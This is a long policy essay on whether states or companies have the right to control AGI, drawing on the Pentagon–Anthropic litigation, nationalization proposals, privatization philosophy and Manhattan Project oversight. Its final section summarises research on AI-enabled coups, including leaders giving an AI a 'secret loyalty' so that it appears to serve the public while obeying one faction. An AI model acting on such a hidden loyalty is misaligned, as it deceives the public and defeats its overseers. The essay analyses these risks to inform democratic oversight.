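The government's deal with the chip maker Intel is the clearest example of how pressure can influence these arrangements. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that the government was taking about 10 percent of the company. Trump said he suggested the stake to Tan and Tan agreed. Tan might have agreed anyway, but a chief executive whom the president has just publicly called on to resign has reasons to say yes that have little to do with the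 merits of the deal.

The government might next take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips are central to AI development. CBS News cites a Semafor report that Trump was weighing one. He had told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal issues, such as possible insider trading charges.

A president who can obtain 10 percent of Intel after demanding its chief executive's resignation might also get an AI company to give him early access to a model, change how it answers questions, or delay releasing it to somebody else. He would not command the company, just as owning a tenth of Intel does not entitle him to design its chips. But he would gain some control over AGI without any legislator voting for it, and a few decisions by a few executives could matter a great deal in AGI development.

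A government's use of private pressure weakens the claim that governments have more right to decide because they answer to citizens. Governments answer to citizens partly through legislation, which forces officials to state what power they want and lets opponents argue against it before a recorded vote. Private pressure avoids all of those steps. Voters can still punish the president at the next election, but only if they know what he asked for.

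### Orders, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company under a Defense Production Act order keeps its owners and managers but must put the government's contracts ahead of its other work. A court can strike down an order that goes beyond the Act, and Congress must periodically renew most of the Act's powers.

The government came close to testing this on a frontier developer in early 2026. The background here is mainly Anthropic's side of the story, taken from its court petition. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, then insisted in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and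 lethal autonomous warfare.

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop those as well. He said it had also threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. He pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

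In March the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, went ahead with the label, determining under two separate laws that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". This allowed him to keep the company's products out of contractors' work for the department.

Anthropic sued over both determinations, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first determination. The law behind it deals with the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the judge held that it did not cover Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI policy.

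On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other determination. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that the Pentagon did not have to prove hostile intent. It accepted that Hegseth had skipped procedures the law requires, but called the error harmless. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

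Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the majority's reasons. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, unlike the majority, thought the law required malicious intent.

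Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

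The Pentagon and Anthropic each have an argument about legitimacy. The Pentagon's is that elected civilians command the armed forces, so a supplier should not decide which lawful operations they carry out. This has some force if the armed forces come to depend on a few AI models, because a refusal built into one of them could work like a veto. Anthropic can reply that it declined to sell its product for two purposes but never claimed command over anybody, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

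Congress could define what counts as "lawful" by passing a law that says when the armed forces may use AI for surveillance or to kill without human approval. Where it has not, the president's officials would largely decide under the Pentagon's demand, and a company would decide under Anthropic's terms. Neither arrangement gives the decision to Congress, which has the best claim to make rules for the whole country.

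The dispute is a second case of a president using pressure without a new law. Congress passed both laws that Hegseth used, but they concern supply chain safety. Anthropic says the appeals court turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches almost every government contractor. It argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The pressure did not give the government control of Anthropic, which was still fighting in court in November. Such pressure could work better on a company with less money or a greater need for military contracts.

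Anthropic's independence also helped the public. People know what the Pentagon asked for, and what Claude refused to do, largely because the company had the means to sue and argue its case publicly. If the developer had been a government office, no outside party would have had a contract to defend.

### A single contractor

The government could go further and pay the leading companies to work together on a single project. Aschenbrenner's Project might take this form. So might the CERN-like consortium that is one of the endgames Altman describes, if it answered to governments. The closest American model is probably the Energy Department's national laboratories. The government owns most of these sites, and contractors employ the staff and manage the work.

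An agency that ran AGI development this way would set the goals, the budget and the security rules. The consortium would decide how to train the models. Congress could cut off the money, and the president could dismiss the head of the agency. In principle, these powers would give elected officials several ways to correct the project.

The merger would weaken one of them. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies were willing to sell it AI models. After a merger there would be nobody else to hire. The Energy Department avoids this problem by owning the laboratories, so it can replace the contractor and keep the buildings, equipment and most of the staff. An AGI agency could do the same only if the government owned the data centres and the model weights. If the consortium owned them, the agency might have to tolerate bad performance or stop the project.

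The companies would also lose their independence. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had plenty of other customers, but a consortium that depended on one government contract could not refuse much. Competition law, the usual legal obstacle to a merger of this size, might not prevent this one, because the officials who enforce it work for the government that would be asking for the merger.

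### Direct ownership

Ackerman wants the government to take ownership of the companies without paying for them. Many readers took his late-October column on nationalization as a call for a bailout, perhaps because France had paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the means of doing it.

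The Act does not suit Ackerman's plan, because its main powers are over contracts and supplies. Those powers could give the president command of much of a company's work, but they would not transfer its shares to the public. If the government seized the shares, the Constitution would require just compensation, as Porcaro explains. Ackerman's plan therefore needs new law and a way around the compensation requirement, unless he would settle for command without ownership.

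Sovereignty means the authority to make the final decision, so this is an argument about legitimacy. Ackerman illustrates it with a draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting. As he describes it, the bill would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. He says this amounts to permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product does not make deaths below it legal. But he has a point that a company with a large financial interest is proposing how much danger other people should accept. Anthropic can answer that it is asking Congress to decide, as a company should if it thinks the decision belongs to elected representatives.

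The larger gap in Ackerman's argument is between "the people" and the officials who would run the companies. He writes that "the people must win" and objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State". If Washington confiscated the companies tomorrow, their new managers would answer to Trump, and the security agencies would get whatever access he allowed. Ackerman hopes for a resurgent American left and may be imagining a different president, but a law that transferred the companies to the government would also give control of them to whoever won later elections. Government ownership by itself does little to give citizens control over such a project.

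### Reasons of money, security and right

Sam Altman, who runs one of the companies that a government project would replace, said in March 2026 that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project. Futurism also quotes him as saying that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory." He does not explain in the quoted remarks why it might be better. He could have meant that a government would be safer, could raise more money or would have a better right to decide, so it would be a mistake to treat the remark as an admission that companies have no right to build AGI.

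The timing of Altman's remarks is another reason for caution, because he was speaking during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when people in the industry were openly worried about nationalization. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want a takeover, at least not then, and that the pressure on the industry would ease if OpenAI reached an agreement with the government and other companies signed on. By October, Altman reportedly favoured several private developers under an international inspectorate.

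Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has warned of nationalization if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the military. A government that acted on the public anger he predicts would be popular for a time, but it would still need another argument to show that it had a right to the companies.

Clayton supports federal involvement for security reasons. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump's argument for stakes is about wealth. Sanders's bill is about both wealth and control, since it includes dividends, votes and board seats. Of the people who want a larger role for the state, Ackerman relies most openly on a claim about who should rule.

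Thierer rejects all of these proposals. In his June article for the R Street Institute, he divides nationalization into "hard" (outright government ownership) and "soft" (equity stakes and profit-sharing deals), and argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. His main objection is economic. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas part-ownership would require officials to pick which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His objection concerns the government's competence, so it would matter just as much if everybody agreed that the government had the right to decide.

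Thierer also says that government control threatens speech and freedom, and this does bear on legitimacy. People may come to rely on AI models for much of what they know about politics. A government that owned the models could then influence what voters learned about it before an election. Its right to run the project depends on those voters being able to judge it, so using that influence would weaken its claim to that right. Kalash shares this worry and would forbid any government with a stake from directing what models say.

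This objection is strong against state command but weak against a small non-voting stake, and Thierer treats the two as much more alike than they are. It also applies to companies, since a chief executive who controlled the country's main AI model could influence the same voters, who could not vote him out.

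## Why a state might have a right to decide that a company lacks

Voters can dismiss a president but not the head of an AI company. To turn that difference into a case for public command, one has to explain why decisions about AGI belong to voters when decisions about cars do not. The explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding what an AGI obeys, and who may use it, is a form of political power.
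2. Political power over people is legitimate only if they have authorised it and have a way to contest how its holders use it.
3. Shareholders and boards of directors supply neither authorisation nor a way to contest decisions.
4. Elections, legislation and courts supply both.
5. A state can therefore have a right to make these decisions that a company lacks.

The argument does not depend on AGI being a weapon, so it still applies if AGI is like electricity, as in Tabarrok's comparison. A company that could cut off electricity to anyone it disliked would have a kind of political power over its customers, and governments generally stop electricity companies from doing that. The conclusion is only that a state can have the right to decide, which is more modest than Aschenbrenner's conclusion. A government that began an AGI project without its legislature's approval would have a much weaker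 claim to that right.

### Deciding what AGI obeys

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, explains why the developer's choices might amount to political power. Developers have to decide which principles to train an AGI to follow, and may write them down in a constitution or model specification. No document covers every case, so somebody has to settle the unclear ones and approve any changes to the document. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decisions, which would give it control over the AGI and the systems the AGI helps to build.

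If AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board could gain power over everyone else. Forethought imagines a project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy, disarms other countries without bloodshed and stops anyone else from developing superintelligence. Such a project would in practice be a world government. Forethought admits that this is speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project can do it alone.

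If progress is slower and rivals keep up, a developer's power might be more like that of a large newspaper or social media company, which democracies usually regulate but leave in private hands. The political power of AGI developers is therefore a matter of degree, and the case for public command is stronger the more power they are expected to have.

### Company boards and political power

Forethought argues that the danger of an accidental world government makes it more desirable for a government to lead the first AGI project. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. An AGI built by a company would probably obey either the chief executive or the company's governing body. If it obeyed the chief executive, he would be close to an autocrat. If it obeyed the governing body, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it and the largest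 shareholders, or ignore them all once he had AGI. Even if everyone followed the company's rules, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

Most of these dangers involve failed safeguards, and better ones might prevent them. But a board's main job is to protect investors from managers, so everyone else would still have no say even if the board did that job perfectly. Aschenbrenner complained that the governance of AI companies collapsed at its first test, but passing that test would not have given the companies a right to political power.

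Forethought calls its recommendations weakly held, and the note is unfinished work on a line of research that the author does not plan to continue. The note also covers only what follows from taking the world-government scenario seriously, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still prefer a private project for other reasons.

Although a company might make a worse ruler, Forethought thinks it is less likely than a government-led project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can step in. A national project has no such authority above it. But like Aschenbrenner, Forethought expects that the government would take over a private project anyway, and in a hurry.

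Two years earlier, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal had made a related case. Their paper *AGI and Democracy* (2024) asks whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. A few people at very few companies are now making that choice, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They argue that no board of directors can adequately represent everyone whose life AGI would transform. They also think that investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will set its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. A company that asks the public for its views still decides which questions to ask.

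It isn't self-evident that a company lacks the right to decide to build AGI. Companies introduced smartphones and social media without a public vote, and legislatures arguably gave permission by not stopping them when they could have. Lazar and Pascal point out that societies have chosen to hold back human cloning, which makes inaction on AGI look more like a choice. But legislators may fail to act because they don't understand the technology or because companies lobby them, so their inaction is weak authorisation for a decision that might affect everyone's future.

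Lazar and Pascal deny that companies may decide alone whether to build AGI, but they do not call for nationalization. They want an explicit democratic decision and, if the answer is yes, deep public oversight and a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

### When an act is the public's own

Philosophers who write about privatization give a fuller account of why governments might have a better right to decide than companies do. Most disputes over private prisons or welfare offices are about results, such as costs or the treatment of inmates. Some philosophers instead imagine a private prison and a public one with identical results, and ask whether anything is still wrong with the private one. This is much like comparing two AGI projects that are equally safe and competent.

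In *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of her earlier book of the same name, Cordelli (2024) argues that something would still be wrong. She takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that a person is free when her ability to form and pursue her own goals does not depend on someone else's private will. People who live near one another need settled rights to pursue their goals without constant interference. But if one person settles everybody's rights by his own judgement, the others depend on his will even when he judges fairly. Only a public authority that acts for all of them can settle their rights without this dependence. Cordelli calls the will of such an authority "omnilateral" and the will of a private party "unilateral".

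So far this is a reason for a democratic legislature to make the laws, but Cordelli also needs to show why public officials should carry them out. Laws leave gaps, and whoever fills a gap helps to decide what other people's rights are. She gives the example of lawmakers with a mandate to pass a law that creates 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors promise them future benefits for passing such a law, and they pass it for that reason. The law creates the jobs, but the donors change their minds and give the lawmakers nothing. The citizens got the law they asked for, and no lawmaker received a bribe. Cordelli says the lawmakers still carried out the donors' will instead of the public's, because they acted to get the promised benefits.

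Since nobody can read officials' minds, Cordelli relies on institutions that make public reasons more likely, such as secure tenure, a duty of loyalty, and limits on lobbying and campaign money. Companies have different incentives. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, recounts an example from Cordelli's book. A firm it calls WorkOpts had contracts to serve 1,200 welfare recipients a year and find jobs for at least 10 percent of them. Its parent company also required an 8 percent profit, and caseworkers had much less time for each recipient. The firm formally did what the government had asked, but it interpreted its duties with profit in mind.

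An AI company could do the same with a model specification that the government had approved. Training an AGI would involve many choices that the specification did not cover, and the company might make those choices to sell more subscriptions.

In *The Case Against Privatization*, the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that a private party can follow the state's order without its act counting as the state's own. The point of punishment, in their view, is to condemn a crime, and a company that locks up a prisoner cannot condemn him on the community's behalf. Similarly, they argue that when mercenaries fight where the state tells them to, the fight is still not the community's own.

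Israel's Supreme Court acted on a related idea in 2009 when it struck down a law that allowed private prisons. Volokh reports that the judges thought a profit-seeking prison would violate inmates' human rights even if it treated them exactly as a public prison would.

Dorfman and Harel argue in *Reclaiming the Public* that institutions are public because they can speak and act "in our name". As Volokh summarises the view, this requires officials to defer to the public's point of view instead of following their own. To do that, they must belong to a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and elected politicians must be able to step in and redirect them. A contractor usually fails the last condition because its contract lets it make some decisions as it likes.

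Dorfman and Harel do not list every task that only officials can perform. Their main examples are punishment and war, so their argument covers an AGI that runs prisons or commands troops, but not one that designs kitchen appliances. Deciding whom a very powerful AGI obeys seems closer to making law, because it would set rules for people who had not agreed to them.

A company might answer that it is building AGI for the good of humanity, a goal that does not belong to any particular state. Volokh notes that Dorfman and Harel exclude humanitarian wars from their argument for a similar reason, since anyone may be entitled to fight for an end that does not depend on the state. This reasoning could justify a company in using AGI to cure a disease, but not in deciding what everyone else may do with AGI, because that would subject people to a rule instead of rescuing them.

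The same reasoning limits what a government may do. A chapter on AI in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024) argues that decisions in the public's name must be transparent and open to public participation and challenge. It finds that AI algorithms often fail these conditions, for structural reasons. An elected government could therefore have the right to command AGI but not to let it rule, and a state that let AGI make its decisions could lose the standing that gave it a better claim than a company. Lazar and Pascal similarly fear that if AGI becomes better than people at governing, officials may let it enforce the rules, then write them, and finally choose society's priorities.

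### Whether a contract can make a company public

Volokh, a law professor who favours judging privatization by its results, thinks these arguments fail. If private contractors escape the standards that apply to public agencies, he says, the government can write those standards into the contract. It can also demand the right to intervene in any decision and to cancel without penalty. Some firms will accept these terms if paid enough. The objection would then apply to badly written contracts rather than to private companies.

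He imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants more cheaply than anyone else and lends them to government agencies. They wear the agency's uniform, learn its customs and obey its managers, while the company keeps the savings on their training. The company is private and exists to make money, but its employees seem to meet every condition that Cordelli or Dorfman and Harel set for public officials. Dorfman and Harel accept that a firm's employees could count as officials under such conditions, though they consider the case "fantastic".

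Volokh also points out that Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies, which politicians protect from political control. If the government dislikes an independent agency's decision, it may have to change the law. It can cancel a contractor's contract or let it expire, so a contractor may be easier to control.

This reply works well against the idea that formal ownership is what counts. If officials can direct and overrule the people doing the work, who employs them matters much less.

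A contract that gives officials the right to intervene helps only if they know when to use that right, which is harder if they can't tell what the contractor is doing. Cordelli warns that a government that contracts out its work loses skilled staff and the knowledge it needs to supervise contractors. Volokh replies that people can judge a house painter's work without being able to paint. But a flaw in what an AGI obeys might not be visible the way a bad paint job is. Even the researchers who build AI systems do not fully understand how those systems work.

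Volokh also objects that real democracies fall well short of the deliberation and shared purpose Cordelli asks of government, so she may be comparing two kinds of illegitimate rule. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, another review of her book, similarly argues that policymaking by public bureaucracies faces much the same challenge as privatization. These criticisms mean that a government cannot claim a right to decide just by being a government, though they do not give companies that right either.

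### Licences, customers and charters

A company could try to meet the demand for authorisation and contest without becoming part of the state, for example by having the law authorise and supervise it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from being sued when customers misused their models. Several certifying bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

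This is a limited source of authorisation. The legislature would approve the certifying bodies, but a developer that disliked their terms could stay out and keep building AGI. Certification would cover how carefully the developer worked, not whether it should build AGI or what the AGI should obey. The scheme would also remove one existing way to contest a company's conduct, because a person harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could no longer sue the developer for it. People might still be better off if the higher standard prevented such harm.

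Ball hopes for "a modicum of order" and accepts that society may need quite different arrangements once advanced AI is established. He does not claim that certification would give a company the right to political power. A legislature could pass a stronger version that required every AGI developer to have a licence, set conditions on what the AGI obeys and let courts hear complaints from the public. A company operating under such a law would have democratic authorisation and a body that could overrule it. The argument from authorisation therefore leaves room for a company to acquire a right to make some of these decisions, provided that the right comes from the public and the public can take it back. If AGI made the company strong enough to ignore the regulator, the licence would no longer give the public much control over it.

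Another reply is that customers consent by contract. Nobody forces them to use an AI model, and they can leave if they dislike how the company runs it. This is a good justification for the company's power to refuse a customer's request or set a price. But a customer can agree only for herself, so she cannot authorise the company to automate her neighbour's job or risk his life.

Being able to choose between suppliers still has some value. Pietro Maffettone, one of Cordelli's critics, suggests that people claiming benefits might have more power choosing among twenty private assessors than dealing with one government office. Cordelli replies that having ten benefactors instead of one may help a person escape abuse but still leaves them dependent on a private will. Maffettone's point seems more important for everyday uses of AI, since someone refused by one company can try another. But competition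 offers no protection if one developer gets far ahead of the rest, which is when that developer would have the most power.

A company can also adopt a charter that commits it to the public good, as Anthropic has done by becoming a public benefit corporation. But the founders and investors choose the charter, not the people it is supposed to benefit. Those people can't enforce it either, because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over how the directors balance interests.

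Anthropic's founders and its independent trust have real power to resist investors, so Lazar and Pascal overstate their case when they say investors will set the agenda under any corporate structure. But moving power from investors to founders gives outsiders no more say. Cordelli remarks that people would choose a democratic government over an enlightened dictator even if the dictator made better decisions. In a benefit charter, a company promises to decide well, but people could fully believe that promise without having given the company authority over them.

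### What the defence contractor shows

Governments already command weapons they did not build. A private company designs a fighter aircraft and profits from it, but public officials decide whether to buy it, which other countries may have it, where it flies and when it may fire. Few people think the state has to own the factory for the air force to be under democratic control. Dorfman and Harel object to mercenaries, who do the fighting, and their objection does not obviously extend to the companies that make the weapons.

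If AGI is similar, the argument supports public control of a few decisions. Elected officials would decide whether anyone may build a system above some level of ability, what it must obey, who may use the most powerful versions and whether it may help design its successor. Companies could do everything else, including most of the research and engineering. The project would be government-run if those were the main decisions, even if the government did not develop AGI itself.

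The division is harder to maintain for AGI than for aircraft. An air force can buy a plane and then decide whom its pilots obey. An AGI's obedience depends partly on its training, so the engineers who choose the training data and reward some answers over others help decide whom it obeys. Officials who approved a specification and returned a year later might find that the company had interpreted it much as WorkOpts interpreted its contracts. The officials would need people inside the project who understood the training and could stop or change it.

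### Whose authorisation

Elections authorise a government only on behalf of its own citizens, so the fourth step of the argument does not cover foreigners. Someone in Indonesia who had to live with American decisions about what AGI obeys could not have voted for the officials who made them, and would have no representative in Congress to complain to.

Cordelli's public will is the will of a citizenry, and Dorfman and Harel's officials act in the name of a particular political community. For people outside that community, its government is another party that makes decisions without them. The contrast between a public will and a private one therefore favours the government over the company only within that community.

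The case against private AGI depends on a difference between ruling people and merely affecting them, as companies already do. If controlling AGI amounts to ruling people, a national government would be ruling billions of foreigners who never authorised it. A defender of a national project could reply that governments often affect foreigners without asking them, for example when a central bank raises interest rates. But that reply works only if controlling AGI merely affects people, in which case a company's lack of authorisation matters much less too.

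## Whether citizens could control a state project in practice

If a government's right to decide about AGI comes from its citizens, that right means little to them unless they can find out what the project is doing and change it. Americans have ways to do this, including elections, congressional hearings and lawsuits. But democratic control of an AGI project would be harder because officials would keep much of it secret from foreign spies, the work might move very fast, and AI might do most of it.

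### The route from voters to the project

Voters would control the project through a chain of people. They elect the president, who appoints an agency head with the Senate's consent. The agency head supervises a project director, who instructs the staff. Congress, the courts, the press and inspectors general (officials who investigate an agency from inside it) can all discover problems along the chain, and some can correct them.

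Secrecy most weakens the president's accountability to voters. Voters cannot punish a president for a decision they have never heard of, and an opponent cannot campaign against it. Speed makes this worse, because AI that improved itself quickly could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence between two elections.

The president can dismiss the agency head at any time, but only has a reason to if someone reports a problem. Dozens of people in government and the AI companies told Gladstone AI, which wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, that the companies' managers and policy staff filter information before it reaches officials. Many researchers wanted to share their concerns with the government, but their employers did not allow it. A project director could filter reports to the president in the same way. The report also warns that a political appointee who happened to oversee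 superintelligence might become more powerful than any leader in history. The Senate would have confirmed that person for what looked like an ordinary senior job.

The need for speed can also shift decisions to lower-ranking people. The president normally decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, but nuclear specialists told Gladstone that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have that authority so they can respond quickly. Gladstone expects that cyber operators in a national AI project would also have to make some decisions at short notice. Voters would then depend on the judgement of people they had never heard of, so it would matter a great deal how narrowly the rules defined those decisions.

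Automation matters most at the staff level. Staff who dislike an order can refuse it, resign or talk to a journalist, but if AI agents do most of the research, only a few people may know what the project is doing. One researcher, using OpenAI as his example, told Gladstone that the "silo" of people with access might eventually consist only of its president, Greg Brockman. The group with access to a state project could shrink in the same way.

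The checks outside the chain are vulnerable too. Congress can cut off the project's funding, but only a few of its members would see the most secret material. A court can act only when someone who knows about a harm sues, and the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Courts are also slow, as Anthropic's long dispute with the Pentagon shows.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

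The Manhattan Project shows how these checks worked in a secret US project. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had to get Congress to fund it without revealing what the money was for. He called this "a constant problem" in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945).

At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as funding the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they wanted to move faster and needed more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says that the war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked a few congressional leaders for $800 million, and they put it into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. Stimson had also asked the leaders to discourage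 questions, and Edmondson found no debate about the item in the records of either chamber.

Congress consented in a very limited sense, since the leaders could have refused. But they knew little about the plan beyond what the officials told them. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of nuclear fission before his meeting. Another senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Legislators in that position can decide whether they trust the people asking for money, but they can't get independent advice on the plan. By agreeing to hide the money, the leaders also prevented every other member from checking it.

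A few members asked questions anyway. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, looked for waste in military spending and paid for his own trips to inspect bases. He became suspicious because the War Department would not let him visit the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1945, Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection, but Engel, who sat on a different one, was angry. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying with public money, and threatened to demand an investigation.

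Patterson replied that he himself did not know the nature of the project, and he scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. In his memo he recommended giving Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge, after Truman became president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns that some of Groves's claims should be taken with "a grain of salt".

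Engel made progress partly because the department needed the House to approve its funds that same week. An AGI project might not depend on Congress in this way, because it could sell AI services. If the law let it keep the revenue, its director would not have to ask Congress for money.

Members of Congress also heard about the Manhattan Project from their constituents. About 120,000 people worked on it, and Patterson thought that some talk was bound to reach Congress. An automated project would employ far fewer people who could talk about it. It would still be hard to hide completely because, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, foreign adversaries would notice how much energy its data centre used. Citizens would probably know that the project existed without knowing what its AI could do or whom it obeyed.

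The press did not inform the public either. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw a member who knew the secret talking to a reporter. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet. This was during wartime, when the government censored newspapers far more than it does now. People who work in Congress told Edmondson that a member today would probably rush to tell the press. She is less sure, because a secret like this would still reach only a few senior members, who tend to be discreet.

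### A vice president who did not know

Harry Truman nearly discovered the project in 1943, when his Senate committee investigating waste in military spending began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford works. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts that Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his inquiries. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Congressional leaders told other members who asked that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

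Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still did not know about the Manhattan Project. President Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Truman learned of the project the next day, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April, when they already had a timetable for testing and using the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months later.

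When Americans elected Roosevelt and Truman in November 1944, they could not have considered either man's views on atomic weapons, and Truman had none because he did not know about the bomb. The election gave him the legal right to decide in 1945 whether to use it, but voters had no way of knowing what he might decide.

What elected officials knew about the atomic bomb project depended on whom the president and his aides chose to tell. Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, met with Stimson and the government's science chief, Vannevar Bush, in December 1941 as part of the project's Top Policy Group, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. But Roosevelt never brought Truman into his circle of advisers. Aschenbrenner's remark that Congress and even the vice president did not know is therefore too simple, since a few people in Congress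 and one vice president did.

### What changed in 1946

The war explains much of this secrecy, and Congress gained more control afterwards. In May 1945, Stimson asked Truman to appoint the Interim Committee to advise on how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that by June the committee was discussing a domestic law, but it also recommended keeping the project secret until the United States had bombed Japan. Voters and most legislators could not comment on the bomb before their government used it.

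In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a commission with sweeping powers. Atomic Archive reports that Groves and Bush told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Some leading physicists accepted the bill, but many scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories opposed it, largely because they thought it would give the military too much influence. Congress passed a different bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

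The Act transferred the bomb programme from the Army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also required the commission to keep a new joint committee of senators and representatives informed. In Patterson's time, members of Congress could "find out nothing officially" about the project and learned only what officials chose to tell them. The Act gave at least some members a legal right to information about it.

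Ordinary citizens gained less, because the Act kept most atomic information secret. They had to rely on a small committee to ask the right questions. Civilian control also did not shrink the arsenal. The commission built new weapons, and in 1950 Truman approved development of the hydrogen bomb.

Congress passed the Act about four years after the project began and almost a year after Hiroshima. It still took control, because the officers who ran the project obeyed the new law. Congress might not have that much time with an AGI project. If the project's leaders acquired superintelligence before Congress had written the rules, they might be able to ignore any law it passed later. *America's Superintelligence Project* therefore recommends establishing the chain of command before the project needs it.

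### Power in a single project

In the research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several. They argue that merging the projects would concentrate power in several ways.

The merged project would have more resources than any one of the companies had, and no Western rival to hold it back. Rivals have the expertise to spot wrongdoing in another AI company and a reason to expose it. They also compete to offer systems that people can trust. After a merger, fewer people outside the project could tell whether its AI served the public or secretly favoured the people who built it.

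Access to the best AI would also narrow. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good products soon and at a reasonable price. A single project would have much less reason to do so, and it could keep its best AI for itself. Hadshar and Davidson think this would leave everyone else with much less power, because future AI might let people do things that were never possible.

The project would also become more closely integrated with the government. Any AGI developer will probably work with the government, but a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. The government and the project would be less independent of each other, and the project could draw on the government's other resources.

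At the extreme, a state project that citizens could not control could help a small group seize power permanently. Leaders with sole control of the most advanced AI would have a large advantage over anyone who might resist them. They could also give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while obeying one person or faction. Forethought's 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* develops this argument, and treats heads of state, military officials and heads of AI projects as possible culprits. It adds that leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeyed only them, and so would no longer need other people's cooperation.

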